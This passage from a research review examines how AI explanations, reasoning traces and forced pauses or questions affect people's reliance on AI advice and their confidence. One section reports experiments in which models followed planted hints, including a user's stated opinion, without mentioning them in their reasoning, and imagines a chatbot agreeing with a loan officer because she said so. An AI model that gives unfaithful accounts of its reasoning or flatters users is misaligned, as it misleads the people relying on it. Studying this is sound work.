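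Seeing advice raised people's confidence in the AI, but the data show that it raised self-confidence only among people who started below average. This is narrower than Colombatto and colleagues' conclusion that advice raised self-confidence. Advice weakened the link between people's self-confidence before and after planning. It made no difference for someone who started at the average. Someone who started one standard deviation below average ended up about a tenth of a standard deviation more confident with advice than without it, and someone who started one standard deviation above ended up less confident by about the same amount. Advice seems to have brought people's self-confidence closer together rather than raising everyone's.

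This small effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042), and it didn't carry over to the last event, which everyone planned without advice. People who copied more of the advice felt more confident in themselves afterwards, but they had chosen how much to copy, so the copying may not have caused the confidence.

The clearer harm was in what people overlooked. The researchers had deleted key steps from the AI's plans without telling participants, one step per plan in the first experiment and three in the second. In the second experiment, people without advice included 25 per cent of the deleted steps in their own plans, compared with 18 per cent of people who saw the advice. The advice still made plans more complete overall, covering 56 per cent of the steps in a model answer instead of 44. (GPT-4 did the scoring.)

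So people can miss what an AI leaves out without becoming more confident in themselves. The loan officer may not notice that a sensible list of reasons leaves out the applicant's savings. In the second experiment, people who felt more confident were more likely to include the missing steps, with or without advice, so lowering everyone's confidence wouldn't be an obvious remedy.

### Longer explanations and trust in the answer

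Other experiments measure people's confidence in the AI's answer. Koch describes one by Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in which 301 participants saw explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Koch infers that readers may also come to feel they understand the subject better. This is plausible, but the result he reports is about confidence in the AI.

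Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who couldn't easily check the AI's answers. They gave high-school graduates eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult engineering entrance exam. The AI had solved four of the problems correctly. Each of the five groups had only 25 people. The percentages below are derived from the paper's published measures.

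| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In the paper's table, traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only two, although according to the abstract they made people accept answers whether or not they were right. The one-sided argument fits that description better, but it also raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones. Only the arguments on both sides clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers. Differences of a few points could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

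People's preferences are a poor guide to which explanations help them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people to compare six ways of laying out a model's reasoning, with a single mistake planted in some of the texts. Participants preferred layouts that started with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding the mistake in plain step-by-step text. They also raised more false alarms about correct reasoning in the layouts they preferred, which they trusted but showed little willingness to check.

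### Possible causes

Researchers have proposed several reasons why an explanation might make people overconfident, but most of the experiments so far can't tell them apart.

Fluency is the most familiar explanation for inflated confidence. The follow-up study cites Fisher and Oppenheimer (2021) to argue that people overestimate their understanding when an explanation reads smoothly. To isolate this effect, a study would have to show people the same reasoning in a smooth and a clumsy version. Full reasoning traces are also a poor example of fluent text. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants who examined long traces called them repetitive and badly organised, and some couldn't connect the premises to the conclusions. If fluency were the main cause, a tidy summary should inflate confidence more than a messy trace. The follow-up shows no sign of that, but its figures are too unreliable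 to rule it out.

People may also mistake the AI's work for their own. Forshaw cites a study by Stone and Storm in which internet users had trouble separating what they knew from what they had looked up. In the first LSAT study, however, people's estimates of their unaided scores didn't rise after they used ChatGPT, which is evidence against this confusion for that task. It may be more likely in writing, where people edit the AI's text until they no longer remember which sentences they wrote.

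A trace may lead readers towards the AI's conclusion before they have formed a view, and they may then stay close to that starting point, a tendency called anchoring. This could explain why the extra button didn't protect the full-trace group. Testing it would mean varying whether people commit to an answer before or after they read the trace. Fernandes and colleagues also suggest that long traces use up the effort people need for checking. They measured effort and how coherent the traces seemed, so their later analyses may help separate the two effects, but someone who finds a trace both coherent and tiring could be overconfident for either reason.

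There is better evidence that the AI's expressed confidence affects users' self-confidence. Koch summarises a randomised experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) in which people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence that an AI expressed. The effect lasted after the AI was gone, and immediate feedback reduced it without removing it. This experiment comes closest to isolating a cause of inflated self-confidence, and the effect doesn't depend on an explanation. It suggests that the AI should report its confidence accurately, which Li and Steyvers' work on confidence signals would also support.

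### When a trace leaves out what mattered

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that traces don't show how a model reached its answer, so even a careful reader can't rely on them to find the weak step. When someone asks a model to explain its answer, it generates more text in the same way that it generated the answer, without drawing on a record of its computation. Sarkar calls the results "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. His example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes.

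A trace that a model writes before its answer is somewhat different because the model uses it while producing the answer. The trace can therefore influence the answer, but it can still omit other factors that influenced it.

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) looked for such omissions by planting hints towards a wrong answer in multiple-choice questions. Eleven models mentioned the hint in only 21 per cent of trials, with rates ranging from 2 to 57 per cent. When Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed a hint, they nearly always said yes.

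Both numbers are hard to interpret. The 21 per cent includes trials in which the hint didn't affect the model's answer, so there was no reason to mention it. The follow-up question may also have led models to answer yes. When Mehta told models in advance to report any hints, they reported hints in 68 per cent of the questions that contained none. Mehta's experiment, run in December 2025, still shows that a model can follow a hint without mentioning it.

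One of Mehta's hints, that a user who was usually correct believed a particular answer, is especially relevant to self-confidence. Models followed this kind of hint about 45 per cent of the time and mentioned it in about 44 per cent of trials. Suppose the loan officer tells a chatbot that she is leaning towards approval and asks for its opinion. It may agree because she said so, then write a page about the applicant's steady income. She would reasonably take this as a second opinion supporting her own, even though it is partly based on what she typed. Reading the page more carefully wouldn't reveal this.

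An unfaithful trace also makes it harder to learn from disagreement. Von Zahn and colleagues think their charts worked because people noticed that the AI weighed factors differently than they did. If a trace doesn't show what the model weighed, a difference between the trace and the officer's reasoning is weaker evidence about either the model or the officer.

Sarkar suggests that a chatbot asked to explain itself should say that it can't, but still offer arguments for and against its answer. Users can weigh these arguments without believing that they describe the model's computation. In Palod and colleagues' study, the group that saw both sides received something similar, without the disclaimer, and accepted the fewest wrong answers. Sarkar also cites older research in which readers understood a text better when a computer asked them questions such as "what do I understand from the text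 so far?"

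## Whether forced pauses and questions improve judgement of AI advice

An interface can make users think before they accept an answer by asking them questions, making them wait, or having them decide for themselves first. These are forms of cognitive forcing, an idea that came to AI from medicine. Many wrong diagnoses result from doctors' biases and poor use of information rather than gaps in their knowledge. A hospital can teach doctors about such biases in advance or interrupt them while they are deciding, with a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out" or a requirement to rule out another illness. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) cite evidence that interruptions improve diagnoses more than teaching does, and they applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

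They suspected that people rarely work through each recommendation and its explanation, and instead form a general opinion of the AI's competence. People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of that competence. If so, a better explanation won't help unless something makes people engage with it.

### Deciding first, waiting or asking for advice

Buçinca and colleagues asked online workers in the United States to make meals lower in carbohydrates, and analysed answers from 199 of them. Participants looked at a photo of a meal and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten. They then chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour.

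A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace in 75 per cent of the meals. In the rest, it did not recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing another. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so a careful participant could compare the list with the photo and notice what was missing.

Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note of its confidence when it was unsure. The researchers compared these ordinary explanations with three kinds of forcing:

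- Participants made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds.
- Participants waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
- Participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace. The middle row is calculated from the other two, given that the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals.

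| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals the AI got right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced pauses and questions more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong. The share of people who followed its wrong suggestion fell from 64 to 48 per cent, and nearly all of those who stopped following it seem to have found the right ingredient. Even so, people who had never seen the AI's suggestions did far better on the meals it got wrong.

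Buçinca and colleagues had also predicted that forcing would improve decisions overall, but it didn't. A loss of about five points on right advice almost exactly offset the gain on wrong advice. That loss could be due to chance, but without it the overall result would have improved noticeably. The same happened when the researchers counted only answers that also named the best replacement. Forcing raised these from 3 to 9 per cent when the AI was wrong, but over all meals they were 33 per cent with forcing and 35 per cent with ordinary explanations.

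The experiment doesn't show what kind of thinking helped. The researchers found no significant differences between the three kinds of forcing, none of which asked people to examine their own reasoning. Someone who waits 30 seconds may spend the time guessing the answer and then check the AI's suggestion against the guess, so waiting would work much like deciding first. Participants may also have just looked at the photo for longer.

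Miller objects that users subjected to this kind of forcing still get an explanation only of the AI's own choice. A participant who decides that the AI has picked the wrong ingredient gets no evidence about the other ingredients. This did little harm when the right answer was visible in a photo. A loan officer who must decide before seeing the software's recommendation may have more trouble, because she might reject bad advice without having a better alternative.

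### Explanations as questions

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) changed the wording of an explanation rather than its timing. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, they proposed that an AI should turn its information about an argument into a question and let the user draw the conclusion.

Someone might argue that self-employed people don't repay loans, citing one self-employed man who defaulted. An ordinary explanation would be that the argument is weak because a single case doesn't establish a general rule. A question might be "If one self-employed man defaulted, does it follow that others will?"

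The MIT Media Lab, where the researchers developed the idea, describes an experiment in which 210 participants judged whether statements were logically valid. Some received questions, some ordinary explanations, and some no feedback. Those who received questions were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than either other group, and were keener to check information against additional sources.

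Comparing questions with ordinary explanations is useful because both can contain much the same information. If people do better with the question, having to answer it probably helps. But the AI still selects what the question is about. The question about the self-employed man points the reader to where the argument fails, which a general prompt such as "are you sure?" wouldn't do.

Recognising a flawed statement is also different from recognising that the AI is wrong. An AI that misunderstood a sound argument could ask a leading question about a weakness that isn't there. People who become more suspicious of every statement will reject more sound ones as well as more flawed ones, so catching more flawed statements doesn't by itself show better judgement. In design guidance that recommends the technique, Microsoft warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells developers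 to test them with the system's intended users.

### Explanations with a part missing

In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de Jong and colleagues (2025) tried withholding part of the AI's explanation, leaving users to work out the rest. According to a summary by *AI Watchdog* (2026), people relied on wrong answers less when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation, but less still when they saw a complete solution.

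Partial solutions may have done better than no explanation because they made people think more, or simply because they gave people information. The comparison with complete solutions is more informative, because a complete solution demands less work and gives people more to check. Complete solutions did better, which fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people caught the AI's mistakes by seeing its route cross a wall. If the interface hides that part of the route, people have to find the mistake without it.

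When people can check an answer, hiding some of the evidence to make them think doesn't seem worthwhile. It may still be worthwhile if the aim is to teach people to do the task themselves. The results concern wrong answers and don't settle how often people rejected right ones. De Jong (2026) adds in *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that the benefits of making people reflect vary between users.

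### Questions about an AI's plan

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most research on overreliance uses multiple-choice decisions with a right and a wrong answer. Someone who asks an AI for a report has a harder job because she must judge several pages that may be good in some places and bad in others. Many AI tools now also show a plan that lists their proposed steps. A user can check the plan to see whether the AI has understood her request, but she can also accept it without much thought.

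Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions about such plans in an online experiment with 214 people in the UK and the US. For each of five writing tasks, participants reviewed a plan and a draft based on it. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, had written both in advance.

| Task | Mistake in the plan |
|---|---|
| Write a short library notice | None |
| Analyse product reviews | One wrong step |
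| Write a persuasive essay | None |
| Reorganise the minutes of a council meeting | One missing step |
| Summarise a news article | Irrelevant extra steps |

The drafts followed the plans, so they contained the same mistakes. Participants rated how ready the AI's work was to use, answered their group's questions, then rated the work again and wrote feedback to the AI.

The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups:

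- **Assumptions (45 people).** Participants picked a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed when it chose that step. They could select an answer from a list or write their own.
- **What if (50 people).** Participants picked the step they considered most important and thought about what would happen if it changed or failed.
- **Both (59 people).** Participants answered the questions about assumptions, then the what-if questions.
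- **No questions (60 people).** Participants pressed a button marked "Proceed".

Ghosh and colleagues used the written feedback to measure overreliance on the three pieces of work with planted mistakes and underreliance on the two without. They counted feedback as accurate if it correctly identified a mistake or correctly treated the work as having none.

| Measure | Order of the groups | Clear differences |
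|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Lowest with assumptions, highest with what if | Assumptions lower than what if (p = 0.008) |
| Underreliance | Lowest with assumptions, highest with no questions | None |
| Accuracy of feedback | Assumptions, both, no questions, what if | Assumptions higher than what if (p = 0.04) |
| Mental effort of the questions | Lowest with assumptions | Assumptions lower than both (p = 0.01) |
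| Rated helpfulness of the questions | Highest with both | Both higher than either kind alone |

In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, the group asked to find assumptions had the lowest rate of overreliance, but it was clearly lower only than the rate of the what-if group, which had the highest. No set of questions clearly reduced overreliance compared with pressing "Proceed". Ghosh and colleagues conclude in their abstract that finding assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, but their results are stronger evidence of a difference between the two kinds of question than of a benefit from either over no questions.

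The published effect size implies that overreliance rates in the assumptions and what-if groups differed by at most about 20 percentage points. The size of the test statistic also shows that the researchers treated each participant's three reviews of faulty work as coming from three different people. Someone who misses one mistake may well miss the next, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests.

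A further analysis in the appendix, which accounts for repeated answers from the same person, reverses the result. It puts accuracy at 33 per cent for the assumptions group, 42 per cent for the group given both types of question, 52 per cent for the group given no questions and 58 per cent for the what-if group. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe this as consistent with their main findings.

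The analysis probably counted right answers as wrong and wrong ones as right. It also shows people as more accurate on the tasks with planted mistakes, while the main results show them as less accurate. If the coding was reversed, the real figures would be 67 per cent for assumptions questions, 58 for both types, 48 for no questions and 42 for what-if questions, which matches the order in the main results.

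People asked to find assumptions might then have done better than those asked no questions after all. But the appendix gives two p-values for that comparison, 0.002 and 0.33, and correcting for multiple comparisons between four groups couldn't account for the gap. The experiment can't support a firm claim either way until the researchers explain the discrepancy.

The conclusions about effort and preference also need qualifying. Participants in the four groups reported similar overall workloads (p = 0.39), so there was no sign that looking for assumptions made the tasks more tiring. According to the abstract, people found what-if questions more helpful than questions about assumptions, but their ratings of the two did not clearly differ. People rated the combination most helpful, although it did not clearly reduce overreliance compared with any other group.

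In separate interviews, 12 people tried questions about assumptions, what-if questions and no questions. Six preferred the questions about assumptions, four preferred the what-if questions, and one preferred no questions. So neither the ratings nor the interviews show that people generally liked what-if questions best.

### Why some questions may work better

The interviews suggest that the questions about assumptions could help people find what to check. One participant skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking it. When the interface asked about assumptions, the participant went back to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI relied on information that wasn't in the source document. Other participants also returned to material they had skipped. A what-if question can prompt the same check, but people must first imagine a different plan and work out its consequences. One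 participant said it took more mental work than expected, and another said it interrupted their thinking.

However, the two kinds of question also gave people different amounts of information. GPT-4o had written possible assumptions for every step of each plan, along with a wrong option, whereas the what-if questions used a standard template. People looking for assumptions therefore read a short commentary on the plan that the what-if group never saw. If this commentary included something close to the planted mistake, it could have improved their feedback even if looking for assumptions is no better a way to think.

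The experiment also tested only weakly whether questions make people reject good work. Only two of the five tasks had no planted mistakes, and one of them was a 45-word library notice meant as a warm-up. The assumptions group had the lowest underreliance, which is encouraging, but more good drafts might have produced a different result.

Ghosh and colleagues write that Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance by making people consider why the AI might be wrong. None of the three designs in the meal experiment asked people to do this, so citing it this way risks treating a 30-second wait as evidence for critical questioning. Similarly, the new experiment asked about the AI's assumptions, so even a clear success wouldn't show that people benefit from examining their own.

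### Failures and mixed results

In a later study of 373 participants, reported in *AI Watchdog*, three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. These decisions are more like the loan officer's than those in the meal experiment were. Participants in that experiment could find the missing ingredient by looking at the photo again, but looking longer at a patient's file may not reveal whether the patient will become violent.

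Forcing may even increase automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites research that found this effect. It also mentions alert fatigue among doctors, who see so many warnings that they stop paying attention to them. A prompt may make the loan officer think about her first application of the day, but by her fiftieth she may click through it without thinking.

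In their review of experiments on reliance, Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the measures with a positive influence, but their summary cites only one paper for it. They describe results for the measures overall as mixed, with several having no effect or a harmful one. They also note that researchers often ignore task difficulty, which can strongly affect how people use advice.

The evidence also comes mainly from single decisions, in which a person receives one piece of advice and accepts or rejects it. *AI Watchdog* is about manipulation in chatbot conversations, and its researchers knew of no experiment that had tested forced pauses or questions as a defence against it. An AI can influence someone gradually over a long conversation, so there may be no obvious moment to make them stop and think.

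### When less overreliance makes decisions worse

Researchers who want to reduce overreliance tend to concentrate on wrong advice. For instance, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an experiment on whether people follow an AI's errors less if they make their own judgement first. In it, 150 people in Spain judged whether defendants were guilty, with erroneous support from an AI. Such a test can measure how many mistakes people avoid, but not how much good advice they would give up.

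A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a prompt makes people reject more of the AI's advice, and let:

- p be the share of cases in which the AI is right
- Δw be the increase in the share of wrong advice that people reject
- Δc be the increase in the share of right advice that people reject
- h be the chance that someone who rejects wrong advice then finds the right answer.

If each case has only one right answer, anyone who rejects right advice gets the case wrong. The prompt therefore changes accuracy by:

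change in accuracy = (1 − p) × Δw × h − p × Δc

The first part is the gain from catching the AI's mistakes, and the second is the loss from rejecting its correct answers. The figures below are for a hypothetical case in which the prompt makes people reject 10 per cent more of both wrong and correct advice (Δw = Δc = 0.1), and people who reject wrong advice find the right answer half the time (h = 0.5).

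| AI's accuracy | Gain on wrong advice | Loss on right advice | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 points | 5 points | −2.5 points |
| 80% | 1 point | 8 points | −7 points |
| 95% | 0.25 points | 9.5 points | −9.25 points |

The prompt reduces overreliance by the same amount in every row, but it always makes decisions worse. The harm grows as the AI improves, because there are fewer mistakes to catch and more correct answers to reject. With an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, the prompt would do more good than harm only if it increased the rejection of wrong advice more than eight times as much as the rejection of right advice. With an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, this threshold rises to 38 times.

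The loan officer has a slightly easier task. She can only approve or refuse, so rejecting wrong advice always gives the right decision, and h is 1. With the software's advice she got 76 of 100 applications right. If a prompt made her reject another 10 per cent of its 20 wrong recommendations and another 10 per cent of its 80 right ones, she would correct two mistakes and make eight new ones. Her overreliance rate, on the older count, would fall from 80 to 70 per cent, which a researcher might report as a success. But she would get only 70 applications right, the same as without the software.

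The same reasoning applies to the meal experiment, where forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right. At those rates, forcing improves decisions overall only if the AI is right less than about 79 per cent of the time. The simulated AI was right 75 per cent of the time, so forcing made little difference overall. If the AI had been right 90 per cent of the time, forcing would have lowered accuracy by between two and three points. These estimates are rough because the five-point loss is uncertain and people might respond differently to a more accurate AI.

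A good question could avoid this trade-off by helping people reject more wrong advice and accept more right advice. Δc would then be negative, and both parts of the formula would be gains. The assumptions group in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern, with the lowest rates of both overreliance and underreliance, although most of the differences were unclear.

A fall in accuracy can also be acceptable if some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose the bank shows the prompt only when the software recommends approval, and the software is right about 80 of every 100 such applicants. The prompt leads the officer to refuse ten more people, two who would have defaulted and eight who would have repaid. If a default costs the bank £10,000 and a repaid loan earns it £1,000, the bank avoids losing £20,000 and gives up £8,000. If the software were right 95 per cent of the time, ten extra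 refusals would avoid only £5,000 of losses on average and give up £9,500, so the prompt would no longer be worthwhile.

The bank could also show the prompt only when the software reports low confidence. Suppose confidence is low for 20 of 100 recommendations, of which 10 are right, and high for the other 80, of which 70 are right. With prompts for only the first 20, the officer would correct one mistake and make one new one, instead of correcting two and making eight new ones. But she would get no prompt for the ten high-confidence recommendations that are wrong.

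## Whether attention to one's own confidence and reasoning adds to the effect

Suppose the loan officer's screen waits 30 seconds before showing the software's recommendation, requires her to record her own decision first, and then displays a question about what she might be taking for granted. If her decisions improve, any of these steps could be the reason. She may have needed more time, or a decision of her own to compare with the software's. Only the question is metacognitive, because it is about her own thinking. To justify adding the question, researchers would have to show that it helps someone who has already had time to think, made a first decision and looked at the software's reasons.

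Most studies test several such steps together. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts*, Singh, Guan and Rieh (2025) gave 40 students up to 25 minutes with Perplexity, an AI search tool, to research how AI is affecting education. A researcher watching their screens sent half of them prompts at suitable moments. Some prompts were about the student's own understanding, such as "What perspectives might you be missing from your current understanding?" Others were instructions to think about what the student wanted from Perplexity's answers, or to write a summary.

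Students who received prompts covered an average of 4.9 topics, against 2.6 for the others. But Singh and colleagues counted the pros and cons of something as separate topics, so students could raise their count just by following the prompt about missing perspectives. More of the prompted students also pursued an idea through follow-up questions (80 per cent against 50), but with nine comparisons and so few students, this difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers didn't measure whether students ended up with more accurate beliefs, and they can't tell which of the five kinds of prompt made a difference.

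Two larger projects come closer to testing self-examination. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to correct people's confidence in their own predictions. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) showed people how they had been using an AI assistant. The table lists the closest test of each component, including the experiments on forced pauses and questions.

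| What people have to do | Closest test | Why it doesn't isolate the component |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Buçinca and colleagues' 30-second delay | People may work out their own answer while they wait |
| Answer first | Buçinca and colleagues' answer-first group | Answering first also takes time |
| Examine the AI's argument | Ghosh and colleagues' questions about assumptions | The questions came with extra information |
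| Rate their own confidence | None of these studies | Ma and colleagues had every group do it |
| Consider why they might be wrong | Ma and colleagues' second study | It took extra thought, partly about the case, and there was no AI |
| See their own record | Ma and colleagues' third study | People also got extra practice |
| See how they use AI | Maier and colleagues' experiment | The feedback also explained the effects on learning |

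### Three ways to correct self-confidence

Ma and colleagues gave participants eight details about a person, such as age, occupation and working hours, and asked them to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the first study, 94 people made a prediction, rated their confidence, saw an AI's prediction and then made a final decision. Those whose confidence was worse calibrated showed more overreliance and more underreliance on the AI. This doesn't show that poor calibration caused the errors in reliance, because people who are bad at predicting incomes are likely to do worse on all three measures.

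The second study tested three remedies without any AI. After ten practice predictions, 241 people made another 20 in one of four groups:

- **Think the opposite (57 people).** Before rating their confidence, participants named details that pointed to the other answer. They also gave the most likely reason for their prediction to be wrong, if it was.
- **Bet (67 people).** Participants could bet up to ten coins on each prediction. They started with 200 coins, worth a dollar.
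- **Feedback (55 people).** Participants first made 20 extra predictions. After each one they saw the right answer and whether they had been overconfident, underconfident or neither. They then saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy. They got no feedback on the final 20 predictions.
- **No remedy (62 people).** Participants only made their predictions and rated their confidence.

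All three remedies made people more accurate than no remedy, but only thinking the opposite and feedback improved calibration. The gain in accuracy from betting suggests that people may do better whenever something makes them think harder, whatever they think about. Ma and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Thinking the opposite also only partly involved participants' own reasoning, since a person can list details that suggest a high income without considering how she reached her prediction.

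The calibration results also need care. Ma and colleagues sorted predictions into bands by confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy, but with only 20 predictions, chance produces large gaps. A perfectly calibrated person would have an average gap of about 16 points if she spread her predictions evenly over five bands, as on the feedback chart, and about eight points if she put them all in one band. A remedy could therefore improve the score by making people use a narrower range of confidence, like Anna, the imaginary officer who was 70 per cent confident in everything. None of the remedies clearly changed how often people were confident and wrong, or unsure and right, so there is little sign that they improved resolution.

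### Relying on an AI after feedback

Ma and colleagues chose feedback for their third study, in which 117 people worked with an AI that showed its confidence and was right 75 per cent of the time. About half the participants had the feedback session first.

| Measure | Group with feedback, compared with the group without |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Better |
| Accuracy before seeing the AI's prediction | Higher |
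| Final accuracy | Higher |
| How often people switched to the AI's answer | No clear difference |
| How often people followed whichever side was more confident | More often |
| Underreliance | Lower |
| Overreliance | No clear difference |
| Final accuracy when people first disagreed with the AI | No clear difference |

The feedback group made 20 extra predictions and saw the answers, so its members may simply have learned to predict incomes better. They were right 78 per cent of the time before they saw the AI's predictions, and the AI's help didn't clearly improve their accuracy.

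Practice could also explain the lower underreliance. In the earlier example, the software could have corrected 20 of the officer's mistakes, but she stayed wrong in eight, an underreliance rate of 10 per cent (8 of 80). If practice reduced the 20 mistakes to ten and she still accepted the advice 60 per cent of the time, she would stay wrong in only four, and her underreliance rate would fall to 5 per cent even though she responded to disagreement as before. Ma and colleagues' last measure largely avoids this problem because it counts only cases of initial disagreement, and it showed no clear improvement.

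The best evidence that the feedback affected reliance is that people more often went with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. This can lead to errors even when the AI's confidence is well calibrated, because the AI will sometimes be confident and wrong, or unsure and right. Ma and colleagues chose 20 cases for the AI. It was right in nine of the ten where it was very confident, and in six of the ten where it wasn't. It was therefore either very confident and right or less confident and wrong in 13 cases, and people who had received feedback had a lower error rate in these. They had a higher error rate in the other seven.

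Other research also gives reason to doubt that seeing a record of performance is enough. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several additions to an interface. People given AI-driven questions became better at following the AI only when it was right. People shown a display of past performance became slightly worse at this, though the change could be due to chance. The paper compares each group with itself in an earlier phase, which is weaker evidence that the questions work better than the display than a direct comparison between the groups would be.

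### Feedback on how people use AI

Maier and colleagues wanted people to keep practising a skill instead of leaving it to an AI. In August 2026, they had 704 UK adults practise ten fraction problems and then take a six-question test without help. During practice, most had an AI assistant that explained how to approach a problem but gave the full answer only if asked.

Some participants also received feedback after each problem. It described how much of the work they had left to the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding in the next problem. It didn't include advice on how much help to ask for. The researchers also gave some participants fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help, but this made no clear difference to either main outcome.

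People who received the feedback asked for full answers on about 11.5 per cent of the practice problems, compared with 16.5 per cent for people who had the assistant but no feedback. They then got about 66 per cent of the test questions right, compared with 60 per cent. The evidence for both effects is fairly weak, because the uncertainty ranges extend to roughly no effect. A group that practised without AI got 65 per cent right, so the feedback may have prevented some harm from using the assistant, but it didn't make people do better than they would have without the assistant.

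Maier and colleagues call this metacognitive feedback, but it did not significantly improve participants' ability to predict their test scores or tell which of their answers were right. In Nelson and Narens' terms, the feedback seems to have changed control without improving monitoring. People may have asked for fewer answers because they had learned that reading an answer gives them less practice. If so, showing everyone the same message might have worked just as well. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the feedback helps people catch an AI's mistakes, since the researchers had designed the assistant to give correct answers.

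A display of how much of an AI's text people have reused shows them their behaviour more directly. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* proposes one for writers, but tested it on only four people.

### Rating confidence and seeing the right answer

Asking people how sure they are is the simplest prompt about their own thinking. Their answers predict whether they will follow an AI. In an experiment with reasoning puzzles, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people who gave the lowest of five confidence ratings then adopted the AI's answer 82 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for those who gave the highest. But they would presumably have felt confident or doubtful without being asked, so the result doesn't show that rating their confidence changes what people do.

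Studies that make people answer first have a similar problem. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who spent longer on their own answer were less likely to let the AI change it. They may have taken longer because they cared more about the question, so forcing others to take longer might not have the same effect.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that rating one's confidence offers little protection against a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first four discussions, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the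 group.

When people saw the right answer after each discussion, the AI that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and the AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 per cent of the time. When they didn't see the answers, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent. So people who rated their own confidence but never saw the answers didn't learn which AI to trust.

This doesn't prove that the ratings were useless, because everyone gave them and there was no group without ratings to compare. Participants also had little knowledge to draw on. In a preliminary test, students got 47 per cent of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing, with an average confidence of 64 per cent. People also learned mainly about the AI from the right answers, and someone who sees an adviser fail four times can stop listening to it without examining her own reasoning.

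Showing people the right answers may not improve their calibration, which is how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) cites evidence that it doesn't, and reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged how likely it was that white blood cells in images were cancerous. For the first 100 images, participants saw the right answer after each judgment, and they were right about 70 per cent of the time. Yet nearly half of their estimates were extreme, at 10 per cent or lower or 90 per cent or higher.

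They then practised with one of three versions of an AI that was right about 94 per cent of the time. One gave only its verdict, one gave probabilities that matched its high accuracy, and one gave more cautious probabilities. When participants later worked without the AI, only those who had seen the cautious version were better calibrated. Their calibration error, where zero is perfect, fell from about 0.063 to 0.041. But they hadn't clearly improved more than the others at telling cancerous cells from healthy ones, so they seem mostly to have learned to be less certain in general.

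Ma and colleagues' feedback gave people the right answers and compared their confidence with their accuracy. That comparison may be what improved their calibration, but showing this would require a group that saw the answers without it. Ma and colleagues also used 20 judgements to estimate how far each person's confidence was off, while *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* notes that researchers often need 100 or more.

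### Reflection in medical diagnosis

Doctors tried to improve their judgement through reflection long before researchers tested it with AI. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* describes the usual theory, in which a doctor quickly recognises a likely diagnosis and then checks it more slowly. The quick step can be surprisingly good. Radiologists who saw medical images for a fifth of a second detected abnormalities with about 70 per cent accuracy. If most mistakes came from poor checking, prompting doctors to reflect should prevent many of them.

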